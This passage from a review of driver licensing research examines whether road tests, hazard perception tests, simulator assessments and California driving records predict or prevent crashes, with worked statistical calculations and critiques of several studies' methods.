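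### A harder road test in California

California's project changed the test instead of the training. The state's old road test usually lasted 10–15 minutes, and examiners marked any error they saw, wherever it occurred. In the new test, the Driving Performance Evaluation, examiners scored specified maneuvers at specified places along a planned route that included a stretch of freeway. The state's researchers had found the new test much more reliable than the old one.

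The new test was also longer and much harder. In *An Evaluation of the Validity of California's Driving Performance Evaluation Road Test*, Romanowicz and Hagge (1995) found that it took 24.8 minutes, compared with 13.6 for the old test, and that 45.6% of applicants failed it, compared with 26.2% for the old test. Experienced drivers with good records did significantly better than novices, as they should on a test of driving ability.

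Thirty offices in southern California adopted the new test in September 1994, while offices in the north kept the old one. In *An Evaluation of the Impact of California's Driving Performance Evaluation Road Test*, Gebers, Romanowicz and Hagge (1998) compared people who applied for their first license in the first half of 1993 with people who applied in the first half of 1995. They followed each applicant's record for two years from the date of application, not the date of the license, so if the harder test kept someone off the road for longer, any crashes this prevented would count in its favor.

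| | Applicants, 1993 | Applicants, 1995 | Crash probability, 1993 | Crash probability, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South (new test in 1995) | 110,412 | 136,135 | 0.1151 | 0.1109 |
| North (old test in both years) | 63,125 | 84,429 | 0.1218 | 0.1183 |

The probabilities are the chance of at least one crash in two years, adjusted for differences between the applicants and the areas where they lived. They fell by 3.6% in the south, but also by 2.9% in the north, where the test had not changed. The change in the north is roughly what would have happened in the south without the new test, so only the difference between the two changes can count as a benefit. That difference was not statistically significant (p = .62). The differences for crashes that killed or injured someone (p = .82) and for traffic citations (p = .58) were not significant either.

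The published numbers also allow a rough calculation of how large a benefit the new test could have had. Gebers and colleagues worked with odds, the probability of a crash divided by the probability of no crash. The logarithm of the odds fell by 0.0410 in the south and 0.0324 in the north, a difference of 0.0086, or a reduction in the odds of just under 1%. The test statistic for this difference was 0.2493, whose square root, 0.499, is the difference divided by its standard error. The standard error is therefore about 0.0172, and the 95% confidence interval is

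0.0086 ± 1.96 × 0.0172, or from −0.025 to 0.042

The results are consistent with anything from a 2.5% increase in the odds of a crash to a 4% reduction. Even with a 4% reduction, the new test would have spared only about 4 applicants in every 1,000 a crash within two years.

This limit is probably too tight. The change in crash rates varied between offices about twice as much as chance would explain, and widening the interval to allow for this moves the limit to between 5% and 6%. The limit also depends on the statistical adjustment. In the unadjusted figures, the share of applicants with a crash fell from 12.93% to 12.40% in the south and from 13.89% to 13.66% in the north. These figures imply a reduction in the odds of nearly 3%, with a limit of about 6.5%. Another change in only one region between 1993 and 1995, such as in policing, could also have hidden a benefit or produced a false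 one.

The study therefore rules out a large benefit but may not rule out a small one. Gebers and colleagues note that even a very small reduction in crashes would have justified the cost of the new test. They recommended that the whole state adopt the test's scoring methods because they were more reliable, but could not recommend bringing back the freeway section, which the department had since dropped to save money.

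Even a small reduction in crashes would not have shown that the new test produced better drivers. The average time between application and license rose from 2.89 to 3.43 months in the south and hardly changed in the north. Southern applicants in 1995 therefore had about 2.6% less time with a license during the two years. That would be more than enough to explain a 1% reduction in crashes, though not every month of driving carries the same risk.

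Only one earlier study had compared the effects of different road tests on novices' crashes. In 1978, Ratz randomly assigned three tests to nine California offices: the standard test, the same test with a higher pass mark, and a new test that focused on safety-related skills. Applicants who took the new test had 12% fewer accidents than the others after adjustment, but the difference was not significant (p < .20). Treating each driver as a separate observation would have made it highly significant, but only three offices gave each test, so a few offices with unusually safe roads could have produced the same gap. The higher pass mark did not significantly reduce accidents either.

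### Peck's argument about required tests

Peck argued in 1994 that researchers should not judge a licensing test by how well its scores correlate with later crashes. People practice because they know they have to pass, and those who fail practice more and try again. By the time they get their licenses, the test has made them both better drivers and more alike, which leaves little difference for the scores to predict. Part of this is restriction of range, but Peck's point is that the test can weaken the correlation by improving the drivers who take it.

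Suppose 1,000 people learn to drive. Half of them would practice thoroughly with or without a test, and each has a 10% chance of crashing in the first two years. The other half would stop practicing early if they could, which would give each of them a 20% chance. With no test, 150 people crash. If the state introduces a test that the second half keep failing until they drive as well as the first half, everyone's risk is 10%, and 100 people crash. The test has prevented a third of the crashes, but a researcher who compares licensed drivers will find no relationship between their scores and their crashes. Scores from first attempts would not predict crashes either, because the people who failed have since caught up.

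A test of something irrelevant, such as whistling, would also produce a correlation of zero. The correlation alone doesn't show whether a test works or has no effect, so the near-zero results from North Carolina are weaker evidence against requiring a road test than they seem.

Peck proposed an experiment in which a state could waive the road test for a large random sample of applicants, or a place without a road test could introduce one. If the test improves safety, people who had to take it should have fewer crashes than people who did not. Gebers and colleagues ruled out a waiver on legal and ethical grounds. They could only compare a demanding test with an easier one, and applicants for both already had some reason to practice.

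Their study still tests part of Peck's argument. The new test failed many more people and delayed licenses by about two weeks, so the pressure to practice and retake should have been stronger. If that pressure led people to practice more, and the extra practice made them safer, crashes should have fallen in the south relative to the north. Any such fall was too small to detect. Perhaps the old test already produced most of the useful practice, or the two-week delay added too little. The researchers had no record of how much anyone practiced, and the National Academies found little evidence that exams affect the amount of practice.

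Peck's argument therefore explains how a road test could prevent crashes without predicting them, but there is no sign in California's results that making the test harder prevented more. The results also do not show what would happen if the state abolished the test. In the imaginary example, the existing test prevents 50 crashes, but a stricter one might prevent no more because everyone already drives well enough under the existing one.

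Researchers can partly avoid Peck's problem by testing people who have not prepared. Romanowicz and Hagge gave the new test to drivers who were already licensed, and told any who asked that the result would not decide whether they kept their licenses. Drivers with accidents on their records tended to do worse, but the comparison included only 42 of them and the difference was not significant (p = .17).

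### Measuring an ability and training for the score

A test score can be much more informative about people who have not trained for the test than about people who have. Experienced drivers scored better than novices on California's new test, and they generally crash less. But years of driving change more than the maneuvers an examiner can score. People also learn to anticipate what others will do, and they grow older and usually more cautious. Among people who learned in the ordinary way, a high score can be a sign of all these things. A course can raise the score by improving only the maneuvers.

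Suppose that, among people with no special training, those who score ten points higher have 20% fewer crashes, with 5 percentage points due to better handling of the car and 15 to better judgment. If an instructor raises a learner's score by ten points through practice on handling alone, we should expect the learner's crash risk to fall by 5%, not 20%. The score is accurate in both cases, and the learner does handle the car better, but the training has changed the relationship between scores and crashes.

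The DeKalb results fit this explanation. De Winter and Kovácsová suggest that the long course focused too much on classroom work and driving-range maneuvers, while safe driving also requires months of independent experience, self-control and suitable attitudes. Gebers and colleagues similarly write of the California project that most accidents do not result from the kinds of poor skill a road test can measure, and that people may not drive in everyday traffic as they do beside an examiner. Neither project measured judgment or attitudes separately, so the results do not establish this interpretation.

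Training for a measure is sometimes useful. De Winter and Kovácsová describe a randomized trial in rural Thailand in which 46.5% of trained motorcyclists always wore a helmet, compared with 20.5% of those not trained. A helmet protects the rider whatever the reason for wearing it, so raising this figure is useful in itself. By contrast, a well-executed left turn helps only with crashes that a badly executed one would have caused. Anyone planning to train people to a test should therefore check whether the behavior it scores prevents the harm or only tends to accompany whatever does.

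A new trial in Pennsylvania may separate exam performance from crash risk more clearly. Walshe and colleagues are randomly assigning about 1,000 learners aged 16 and 17 to six hours of professional driving lessons, about two hours of online training in spotting hazards and staying attentive, or an online course on vehicle maintenance and seat belts. They will record who passes the state licensing exam at the first attempt, then use a smartphone app to count the new drivers' hard braking events per 100 miles, as a stand-in for crash risk. The main data collection should finish in December 2027. They expect better exam results from the driving lessons, which teach the skills the exam measures, and lower crash risk from the hazard training. If both predictions are right, choosing the training with the better exam results would mean choosing the less safe one.

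## Driving tests that did separate riskier drivers

Later studies found driving tests whose results correlated with crashes. Most of these studies followed thousands of drivers, and they measured things such as how often people failed the test or how quickly they noticed a danger on a screen, rather than points lost on a single drive.

### Counting failed attempts

Young drivers in New South Wales, Australia, had to pass a road test and a hazard perception test, which measures how soon a person notices trouble developing in a video of traffic. In *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test*, Boufous, Ivers and colleagues (2011) studied 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 in their first year on a provisional license. They linked each driver's questionnaire answers to records of test attempts and police-reported crashes, and adjusted for social background, risky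 behavior and how people had learned to drive.

New Zealand introduced a new road test for older drivers in May 1999, repeated every two years from age 80. Researchers followed everyone who entered the system in its first three years and recorded who had an injury crash in the next two years. They adjusted for age, sex, minor traffic violations and whether the person lived with another licensed driver, which may affect how much an older person needs to drive.

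In the largest study, *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) began with all 136,643 people under 25 who first took Ohio's road test in 2018, and followed 123,294 of them for a year after they got their licenses. The researchers adjusted for age, neighborhood income and education, and time spent with a learner's permit, but had no data on how far each person drove.

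| Drivers | Test result | Crash risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, aged 17–24 | Four or more road-test failures, compared with none | 1.79 times | 1.20 to 2.65 |
| New South Wales, aged 17–24 | Two or more hazard-test failures, compared with none | 1.83 times | 1.27 to 2.63 |
| New Zealand, aged 80 and over | Each road-test failure | 1.33 times the odds | 1.14 to 1.55 |
| Ohio, under 25 | Each road-test failure | 1.08 times | 1.05 to 1.12 |

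Repeated failure is more informative than a single failure because luck plays a smaller part. Suppose a competent learner has a 50% chance of passing each attempt, a poor learner has a 20% chance, and neither improves. The poor learner is 1.6 times as likely to fail once (80% against 50%), but 6.6 times as likely to fail four times in a row (41% against 6%).

Few drivers fail the road test four times, however. The National Academies' figure that 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts comes from the New South Wales study. If it applies to the whole sample of 20,822 drivers, fewer than about 625 failed four times. Even if the remaining 3% had all failed four times, and everyone else had the same crash risk as those who passed first time, that 3% would account for only about 5% of the drivers who crashed.

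The results for smaller groups in New South Wales are harder to interpret. Women who failed the road test four times had a particularly high risk (2.10 times, interval 1.20 to 3.68). Failing the hazard test twice was associated with a higher risk among men (2.5 times, interval 1.5 to 4.1) but not among women. Drivers from rural and remote areas who failed the hazard test twice had 5.53 times the risk, but the interval (1.63 to 18.71) is too wide to tell us much about the size of the effect.

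Failing may also reflect something other than poor driving, such as low income. In Ohio, 38.5% of applicants from the poorest tenth of neighborhoods failed their first road test, compared with 25.4% from the richest tenth. Drivers from the poorest neighborhoods also had more crashes in their first year, 176 per 1,000 compared with 98. Walshe and colleagues adjusted for neighborhood, but household incomes can vary widely within a neighborhood. If failing partly reflects income, it would still identify a riskier driver, but teaching that driver to pass might do little to prevent crashes.

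### How a hazard perception test works

A hazard perception test usually consists of video clips, each 7 to 60 seconds long and shown from the driver's seat. In each clip, another road user does something that would force the driver to brake or steer, and candidates click a mouse or tap the screen when they see it developing. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026), written for the transport agencies of Australia and New Zealand, describes how researchers build and score the clips.

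Test makers either record hundreds of hours of real driving or script computer-generated scenes based on common crashes. Experts choose clips with one clear hazard and mark the earliest moment a driver could see it coming. The scoring window runs from that moment until a collision would occur or until it would be too late to avoid one. The official British test divides the window into five parts, worth five points down to one. Suppose a cyclist starts to swing out around a parked van 12 seconds into a clip, and the car would hit the cyclist at 17 seconds. A candidate who clicks at 12.6 seconds earns five points, one who clicks at 15.5 seconds earns two, and one who doesn't click earns none. The candidate's final score combines the results from all the clips.

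Before using a clip, test makers try it on novices and experienced drivers. They generally keep clips on which experienced drivers do better, in some tests by at least 200 milliseconds on average, and may drop any that too many experienced drivers get wrong. The finished test therefore separates the two groups partly because its clips were chosen to do so. Crash records are a more independent check, because test makers do not usually choose clips based on which drivers later crash.

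A simple product shows why such a test might reveal more than an ordinary drive:

crashes per year = dangerous situations per year × share of them that end in a crash

In a 25-minute road test, an examiner may not see a single dangerous situation and cannot safely create one. The examiner can count wide turns and missed signals, but learns little about how the candidate responds to danger. One computer-generated test that Raftery and Wundersitz describe contains ten hazards in ten minutes. Every candidate also sees the same hazards, which removes the noise that varying traffic adds to road test results.

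The clips measure only part of the second term, because a driver can notice a hazard and still brake too late. They provide almost no information about the first term, which depends on how far, how fast and at what hours a person drives. A learner who would look at a phone while driving also won't do so during the test.

Clicking is also an imperfect measure of noticing. A candidate may click in response to the wrong object, and a cautious person may click sooner than a bold one who noticed the same thing at the same time. Someone who spots the danger before the scoring window opens may get no points, though researchers who checked for this did not find that it had affected their results. The newer hazard prediction test avoids some of these problems. The screen goes black just as the hazard starts to appear, and the candidate says what will happen next. Freezing the picture instead of blacking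 it out does not separate novices from experienced drivers, probably because novices then have time to search it for clues. Two studies compared clicking with prediction on the same hazards. In one, only prediction separated the groups, while in the other both did and clicking gave the larger difference.

### Queensland and the choice of a pass mark

Queensland introduced a hazard perception test for new drivers in 2008. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, asked a large sample of young drivers for their test scores and past crashes, then asked about new crashes a year later. They counted only active crashes, in which the driver's vehicle was moving but not parking or reversing. After adjustment for age, sex and amount of driving, drivers who scored below a pass mark were 25% more likely than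 the others to have an active crash in the following year (interval 6% to 48%). They were also 17% more likely to have had one before the test (interval 6% to 29%).

The researchers chose this pass mark because it gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity in their own data. Sensitivity is the share of drivers with crashes who would fail, and specificity is the share of drivers without crashes who would pass.

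Like McRae's weights, a mark chosen in this way tends to separate the drivers used to choose it better than it would separate others. Even if the test were useless, drivers below some marks would have more crashes than those above by chance. The published interval of 6% to 48% was calculated as if the researchers had fixed the mark in advance. If they had, a useless test would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time. But if they chose the mark using the same crashes, and could place it anywhere in the middle 80% of scores, that chance rises to roughly 15%, according to a standard statistical approximation.

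That is the least favorable case. If they chose the mark using the earlier crashes, the result for later crashes would need little or no correction. They also found a relationship that does not depend on any pass mark. Raftery and Wundersitz report that each extra second of response time went with 21% more crashes in the year after the test and 10% more before it. So the relationship is probably real, but the 25% is uncertain. Searching for a mark would tend to raise it, while mistakes in people's reports of their own crashes would probably lower it. Applying the same mark to a new group of drivers and using official crash records would give a better estimate.

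In Britain, where the hazard test became part of licensing during a long survey of new drivers, the relationship between scores and crashes was weaker. Among those who passed, the highest scorers reported a crash rate only 4.5% below that of the lowest, excluding crashes during low-speed maneuvers. The survey also compared people who took the test with those who got their licenses before it existed. Raftery and Wundersitz give a difference of 3% in first-year crashes, with the same exclusion, for which drivers accepted some blame. Association for Psychological Science's *Learning How to Look Leads to Safer Drivers* gives a much larger reduction, 11%, and puts the number of accidents prevented at nearly 10,000 a year. This comparison bears on whether the test reduced crashes, but drivers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and only about half of those who received the first questionnaire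 after their road test returned it.

### A simulated drive in Ohio

Ohio's virtual driving assessment requires people to respond to hazards as well as notice them. Applicants sit at an ordinary computer with a steering wheel and pedals and drive a planned route for about eight minutes. According to *Simulator Pre-Screening of Underprepared Drivers Prior to Licensing On-Road Examination* (Grethlein, Winston and colleagues, 2020), the software includes situations that often lead to serious crashes, such as a car ahead that brakes suddenly. It gives directions but never prompts the driver to react to traffic.

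In a pilot with 4,308 applicants, Grethlein and colleagues used the simulated drives to predict who would fail the road test that followed. Applicants predicted to fail were 3.07 times as likely to do so as the rest. The model's overall accuracy was 76.1%, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been almost as accurate, because 74.6% of applicants passed.

In *Novel use of a virtual driving assessment to classify driver skill*, Walshe, Elliott and colleagues (2022) sorted 33,249 simulated drives into 20 clusters of similar driving, then grouped the clusters into four classes. These ranged from "No Issues", for careful, skilled drivers, to a class with many control problems and reckless behavior. The researchers labeled the classes using only the simulated driving, not the road-test results.

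*Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (Walshe and colleagues, 2023) followed 16,914 new drivers under 25 through police crash records to compare crash risk across the classes. It used a Cox model, which compares the rate of first crashes among drivers who have held their licenses for the same length of time and have not yet crashed, so it can include people with different lengths of follow-up. Crash risk was 10% below average in the best class (interval 6% to 13%) and 11% above average in the worst (interval 1% to 22%). Adjusting for age, sex and neighborhood did not change this pattern.

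The worst class was therefore about 23% riskier than the best (1.11 ÷ 0.90). Everyone in the study had just passed the road test, so the simulator detected differences that the pass-or-fail result had missed. But getting a license at 18 went with a risk 16% above average (interval 6% to 27%), so age at licensing was about as informative as the worst simulator result. The study had no mileage data. An independent replication would be useful because, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management, one of the researchers, Winston, is an inventor of such an assessment and owns a stake in the company that supplies it.

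### The 2025 National Academies project

Researchers on the National Academies project tried to find out which parts of an exam identify risky drivers. They recruited 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State and randomly assigned some of them to hazard perception training. All the students were to take hazard tests before and after, and to install a phone app that recorded speeding, hard braking, phone use and other risky driving. The average test score rose from 39% to 63% in the trained group and from 38% to 40% in the control group.

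The researchers then sorted 858 drivers into four groups by what the app had recorded. The lowest-risk group averaged 10 risky events per 100 miles, and the highest-risk group, which had only 56 drivers, averaged 71.

The hazard test covered intersections, curves and rear-end situations (where the driver might hit the vehicle ahead). Only scores on the rear-end questions were related to driving risk. Each additional 10 percentage points on these questions was associated with roughly 20% lower odds of being in the highest-risk group (p = .048). Because the test had three types of question, a result this weak could easily be due to chance. A second analysis, which used all four risk groups, gave stronger evidence (p = .007). In that analysis, each additional 10 points was associated with 11% lower odds of being in a higher-risk group.

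The researchers list adjustments for location, sex, race, age and income in these analyses, but not for whether a student had received the training. Since the training raised scores by more than 20 points, many high scorers may have been trained students rather than students who were already good at spotting hazards. The training had mixed effects on driving, since distraction increased less among trained students than in the control group, but speeding also fell less.

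A trial in California used crash records to test whether a version of the same training reduced crashes. Raftery and Wundersitz report that trained drivers did better on the hazard test but did not have significantly fewer crashes overall in the next year, although trained men had fewer than untrained men. Hazard scores did not correlate with crashes, whether drivers took the test before or after training. This is the clearest negative result for hazard tests, and the Washington project used the same kind of test.

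The Washington researchers also had full road-exam results and app data for 312 drivers. They built a model to predict each driver's risk group from 122 exam items. It was right for 94.0% of the 248 drivers used to build it, but for only 35.9% of 64 more recent drivers. The National Academies compare the 35.9% with the 25% expected from random guessing among four groups. But 25 of the 64 drivers were in the lowest-risk group, so assigning every driver to that group would have been right 39% of the time, more often than the model. Only 2 of the 64 were in the highest-risk group, too few to show whether the model finds the most dangerous drivers.

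The researchers also combined the 82 items the model had kept into 12 groups of related errors. Two groups were associated with higher risk: poor lane control and intersection speed (1.29 times the odds, interval 1.05 to 1.58), and parking failures (1.33 times, interval 1.08 to 1.64). Parallel parking was also among the few items that differed in Campbell's 1958 study. But another group, made up of different parallel parking errors, showed no such association, and the researchers had chosen the 82 items using mostly the same drivers. The parking result therefore needs testing on new drivers before examiners give it more weight.

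The project's other main limits come from the app, which only about two-thirds of participants installed and which could wrongly count passenger trips as driving. It recorded risky driving rather than crashes, and the National Academies recommend checking the results against crash and citation records. The hazard test had no time limit and used the same questions each time, so some students may have learned the answers.

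### What a relative risk of 1.25 means in numbers of people

A driver who fails a test with a relative risk of 1.25 is 25% more likely to crash than one who passes. To turn this into counts, we need a base rate. In the Ohio study of road-test failures, new drivers had 142.9 police-reported crashes per 1,000 people in their first year. Suppose that each crash involved a different driver, and that people who pass the test crash at this rate. Then among 1,000 people who fail:

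- 143 would crash even if they had the same risk as those who pass
- 36 more crash (25% of 143)
- 821 do not crash that year

The table repeats the calculation for other relative risks, and for a kind of crash that is 100 times as rare.

| Relative risk | Would crash anyway | Additional people who crash | Do not crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 (lower limit in Queensland) | 143 | 9 | 848 |
| 1.25 (Queensland estimate) | 143 | 36 | 821 |
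| 1.48 (upper limit in Queensland) | 143 | 69 | 788 |
| 1.83 (two hazard-test failures, New South Wales) | 143 | 119 | 738 |
| 1.25, for crashes 100 times as rare | 1.4 | 0.4 | 998 |

An authority that kept all 1,000 people off the road for a year would hold back 821 who would not have crashed. The 36 additional people are a statistical excess, so nobody can pick them out from the other 143. If they crash more because they drive more or drive on worse roads, better hazard perception would not prevent those crashes. A relative risk of 1.25 could still justify a cheap measure, such as a free lesson for everyone who fails. For the rarest crashes, even that would mean about 2,800 lessons for each additional person who crashes.

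At Ohio's base rate, the Queensland relative risk of 1.25 corresponds to a correlation of at most about .05. In the early studies, McRae's reweighted score had a correlation of about .04, and nobody regarded it as a success. Researchers would need roughly 3,100 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .05, so the newer studies succeeded where the older ones failed partly because they included more drivers.

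### What the successful tests have in common

Some measures in these studies worked better than others on the same drivers, so sample size is not the whole explanation. The best example is the Ohio road test, where the number of times people had failed was related to their crashes, but their penalty points on the attempt they finally passed were hardly related. Over the first year, each extra point multiplied the crash rate by 1.00 after rounding. The final score comes from one drive, when everyone was good enough to pass, while the count of failures draws on several drives and reflects how much applicants differed when they first came to the test.

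Variation among candidates may also help explain the New Zealand result. Learners can wait until they are ready, but drivers over 80 have to take the test at a set age, and by then some have lost much more of their sight or attention than others. Raftery and Wundersitz cite research in which older people's hazard perception worsened as their vision and mental abilities declined. The differences a road test could detect may therefore be larger among 80-year-olds than among 18-year-olds.

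The hazard tests and the simulator measure each candidate repeatedly in one sitting by presenting a series of staged hazards. The Washington results suggest that the choice of hazards matters too, since questions about curves and intersections were unrelated to risk. In New South Wales, failing the hazard test twice was associated with about as much extra risk as failing the road test four times. Staged hazards may therefore reveal more per attempt than an ordinary drive. But if far fewer people failed the hazard test, failing it twice could be as unusual as failing the road test four times, and the comparison would then provide little evidence about the hazards.

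## Past violations and crashes as predictors in California

A driver's official record covers years of driving, much longer than a road test, which lasts half an hour at most. The California Driver Record Study tests how well such a record predicts crashes. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles began the study in the 1960s and follows a 1% sample of licensed drivers, those whose license numbers end in 01. Its researchers count each driver's citations (mostly traffic tickets) and crashes in one period, then count the crashes in the next.

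The California studies compare citations from one period with crashes from a later one, because police often write a ticket after a crash. The correlation between citations and crashes was .213 when both were counted over 1993–98, but .146 when citations from 1984–89 were compared with crashes in the following six years.

### Differences between groups

Gebers (2003), in *An Inventory of California Driver Accident Risk Factors*, gives results for 184,836 people who held a license throughout 1993–98.

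| Citations, 1993–95 | Drivers | Share of drivers | Average crashes, 1996–98 | Drivers with no crash, 1996–98 | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 124,136 | 67.2% | 0.126 | 88.6% | 56.0% |
| 1 | 37,526 | 20.3% | 0.178 | 84.3% | 23.9% |
| 2 | 13,446 | 7.3% | 0.223 | 80.7% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 5,283 | 2.9% | 0.248 | 79.3% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 2,293 | 1.2% | 0.274 | 77.3% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1,057 | 0.6% | 0.304 | 74.4% | 1.2% |
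| 6 or more | 1,095 | 0.6% | 0.307 | 75.3% | 1.2% |

The last column is the number of drivers in each group multiplied by their average number of crashes. A crash between two drivers counts once for each of them.

Drivers with six or more citations had 2.4 times as many crashes as drivers with none, but about 75% of those with six or more had no crash in the next three years. The correlation between citations and later crashes was only .096, so citations explained less than 1% of the variance in crashes. That correlation is still about twice the one implied by Queensland's hazard test. Because crashes depend partly on chance, even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about .34.

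An insurer can use such a weak correlation to set premiums without knowing which customers will crash. Among 1,000 customers with six or more citations each, it can expect about 307 crashes over three years, and the total will probably fall between 270 and 345. The correlation is much less helpful to a licensing authority that has to decide about one of these drivers, because a prediction that the driver will crash within three years would be wrong three times out of four.

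### Why removing the worst drivers prevents few crashes

A group's share of all crashes depends on its size as well as its risk:

share of crashes = share of drivers × (group's crash rate ÷ average crash rate)

Drivers with six or more citations crash about twice as often as the average driver, but they are only 0.6% of drivers, so they have 1.2% of the crashes. To account for half of all crashes, they would need to crash 84 times as often as average, or nearly 13 times each in three years. Taking them off the road might prevent slightly more than 1.2% of crashes, up to a limit of about 2%, because a crash involves about 1.7 drivers on average and might not happen if one of them were absent.

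A stricter authority could remove all 9,728 drivers with three or more citations. They made up 5.3% of the sample and had 9.3% of the later crashes, but about 7,570 of them had no later crash.

Training the worst drivers would prevent fewer crashes than removing them. If training made drivers with six or more citations crash only as often as drivers with none, total crashes would fall by 0.7%. If it did the same for every driver with at least one citation, total crashes would fall by about 17%.

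Ferreira (1971), in *The Effect of Removing Accident Repeaters From the Road*, simulated a rule that took drivers off the road at the end of the year in which they had their second crash. The rule would have removed 3.9% of a sample of 7,842 Californians after three years. These drivers had about 8% of the sample's crashes in the fourth year. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because as many as 68% of Californians with revoked licenses kept driving.

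Ferreira was responding to a popular claim that 15% of drivers cause half of all accidents. Figures like this are misleading because crashes are rare. Fewer than 1% of drivers have all the crashes in any single week, but that doesn't mean the other 99% are safe. Similarly, in Gebers's data, the 13.5% of drivers who had all the crashes in 1993–95 had only 20% of the crashes in 1996–98.

### Why citations predict crashes slightly better than past crashes do

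Past citations correlated .096 with later crashes, and past crashes correlated .074. The UNC Highway Safety Research Center also found that past violations predicted crashes slightly better than past crashes did, with similarly low correlations. Drivers with three or more crashes in 1993–95 were the riskiest group, averaging 0.456 crashes in the next three years, but there were only 333 of them.

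In a 1971 passage that Gebers and Peck quoted in their 2000 study, Peck, McBride and Coppin gave two reasons why citations predict future crashes better than past crashes do. Citations are more frequent, so their counts are more stable, and some of the behavior that leads to citations also leads to crashes. There is some direct evidence for the second reason. Drivers with four or more citations had 2.3 times as many crashes as drivers with none, and 3.6 times as many crashes for which police held them at least partly responsible.

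We can use the mixed-Poisson model to estimate roughly how the two reasons combine. Gebers and Peck report that drivers averaged 0.56 citations over 1989–91, with a variance of 1.10. In the model, the excess of the variance over the mean reflects lasting differences between drivers. This excess is about 49% of the variance for citations, compared with 12% for crashes.

If drivers' crash rates never changed, crash counts from two successive three-year periods would therefore correlate about .12. The actual correlation between 1986–88 and 1989–91 was .091, according to Gebers and Peck (1994), in *An Inventory of California Driver Accident Risk Factors*, an earlier edition of the 2003 compilation. Citations from 1986–88 correlated .120 with the later crashes. Dividing by the square roots of the two shares removes the effect of chance:

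.120 / (√.49 × √.12) ≈ .5

A driver's underlying tendency to get citations correlates only about .5 with the underlying tendency to crash. Past crashes measure almost exactly the tendency to crash, but with a great deal of noise. Citations were the better predictor in California because they contain much less noise.

The result could be different elsewhere. Gebers (1999), in *Strategies for Estimating Driver Accident Risk in Relation to California's Negligent-Operator Point System*, describes a study of about two million drivers in British Columbia in which past at-fault crashes predicted later at-fault crashes better than citations did. Which measure predicts better can also depend on how many drivers an authority wants to flag. California gives drivers penalty points, mostly for moving violations. In Gebers's sample of about 140,000 drivers, the 1,000 with the most past crashes had 490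 crashes over the next four years, compared with 453 for the 1,000 with the most points. But among the top 10,000 on each measure, those with the most points had more crashes (3,619 against 3,396).

### Longer and fuller records

If noise is what limits the predictive power of crash records, a longer record should improve predictions from crashes more than predictions from citations. The 2003 compilation provides a way to test this.

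| Record used | Past crashes | Citations | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, to predict the next 3 | .074 | .096 | .103 |
| 6 years, to predict the next 3 | .100 | .104 | .116 |
| 6 years, to predict the next 6 | .131 | .146 | .164 |

Doubling the length of the earlier record raised the correlation for past crashes by about a third, but raised the correlation for citations by less than a tenth. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts correlations of .099 for crashes, which is almost exactly right, and .111 for citations, which is higher than the actual correlation. Citations may have fallen short because some of the older ones no longer reflected how people drove. Much of the improvement in the last row comes from counting later crashes over a longer period, which also makes the outcome less noisy.

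Penalty points, which combine citations and crashes, were the best predictor in every row. Drivers get one point for an ordinary moving violation, two for a serious one, and one for a crash they were at least partly responsible for. Drivers with no citations and no crashes in 1993–95 averaged 0.120 crashes in the next three years, while those with at least four citations and two crashes averaged 0.379.

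Narrower counts predicted later crashes less well, even when they seemed more relevant. Crashes for which the driver was at least partly responsible had a correlation of .051 with later crashes, compared with .074 for all crashes. One likely reason is that far fewer drivers had such a crash. Leaving out citations that courts dismissed because the driver attended traffic school reduced the correlation between citations and later crashes from .096 to .078. California left these dismissed citations out of its count, but in the 1999 study each one raised the odds of a later crash by 41%, compared with 10% for each other citation.

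### Why serious offenses predict poorly

Citations for major offenses (drunk driving, reckless driving and hit-and-run) hardly predicted crashes, even though these offenses are much more alarming than ordinary speeding. The correlation between major citations and later crashes was .008. Drivers with no major citations in 1993–95 averaged 0.151 crashes in the next three years, compared with 0.168 for those with one and 0.193 for those with three or more.

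Major offenses are rare, which alone would keep the correlation low, but the differences between the groups are also small. In the 1999 study, people cited for drunk driving averaged 0.25 crashes over the next four years, compared with 0.29 for those cited for speeding, 0.40 for those cited for following too closely, and 0.15 for those with no citations.

In 1994, Gebers and Peck suggested that the offenders were dangerous but that the consequences of conviction made them less so. Some went to jail or lost their licenses, while others faced higher insurance costs, family pressure or the loss of a job. This is plausible, but Gebers and Peck did not measure how much the offenders drove after conviction or whether they drove more carefully. The figures also count every reported crash equally, so they do not show whether drunk drivers had worse crashes.

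### Trying to identify individual drivers

In their 2000 study, Gebers and Peck used more information to try to predict which drivers would crash in 1989–91. They used each driver's citations and crashes from 1986–88, along with age, sex, license type, medical conditions and facts about the driver's ZIP code. They built their equations on 76,194 drivers and tested them on 76,737 others, of whom 10,228 (13.3%) crashed. They set each equation's cutoff so that it would flag about as many drivers as crashed.

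| What the equation predicted | Drivers flagged | Flagged drivers who crashed | Share of the 10,228 identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 10,219 | 2,331 | 22.8% |
| Citations | 9,478 | 2,140 | 20.9% |
| A mix of crashes and citations | 9,841 | 2,676 | 26.2% |

Drivers flagged by the crash equation were almost twice as likely to crash as the rest, but 77% of them did not crash. The equation identified 23% of the drivers who did crash, while flagging people at random would have identified about 13%. Gebers and Peck conclude that driving records can predict risk for groups, but that predictions for individuals inherently have large errors.

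The 26.2% for the mixed equation may be too high. By the study's own figures, that equation's predictions should correlate about .14 with later crashes, lower than the .158 for the crash equation, so it should not have identified more of the drivers who crashed. Gebers and Peck describe scoring drivers with the weights for crashes and citations in 1989–91, the period they were trying to predict. If they applied these weights to drivers' records from those years, the score was calculated partly from the same crashes it was meant to predict. The 22.8% is a safer estimate of how well past records identify drivers who will crash.

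More elaborate statistical methods are unlikely to improve predictions of individual crashes. California DMV (2020) compared several regression methods on the state's driver records, and none did better than ordinary least squares, the simplest of them.

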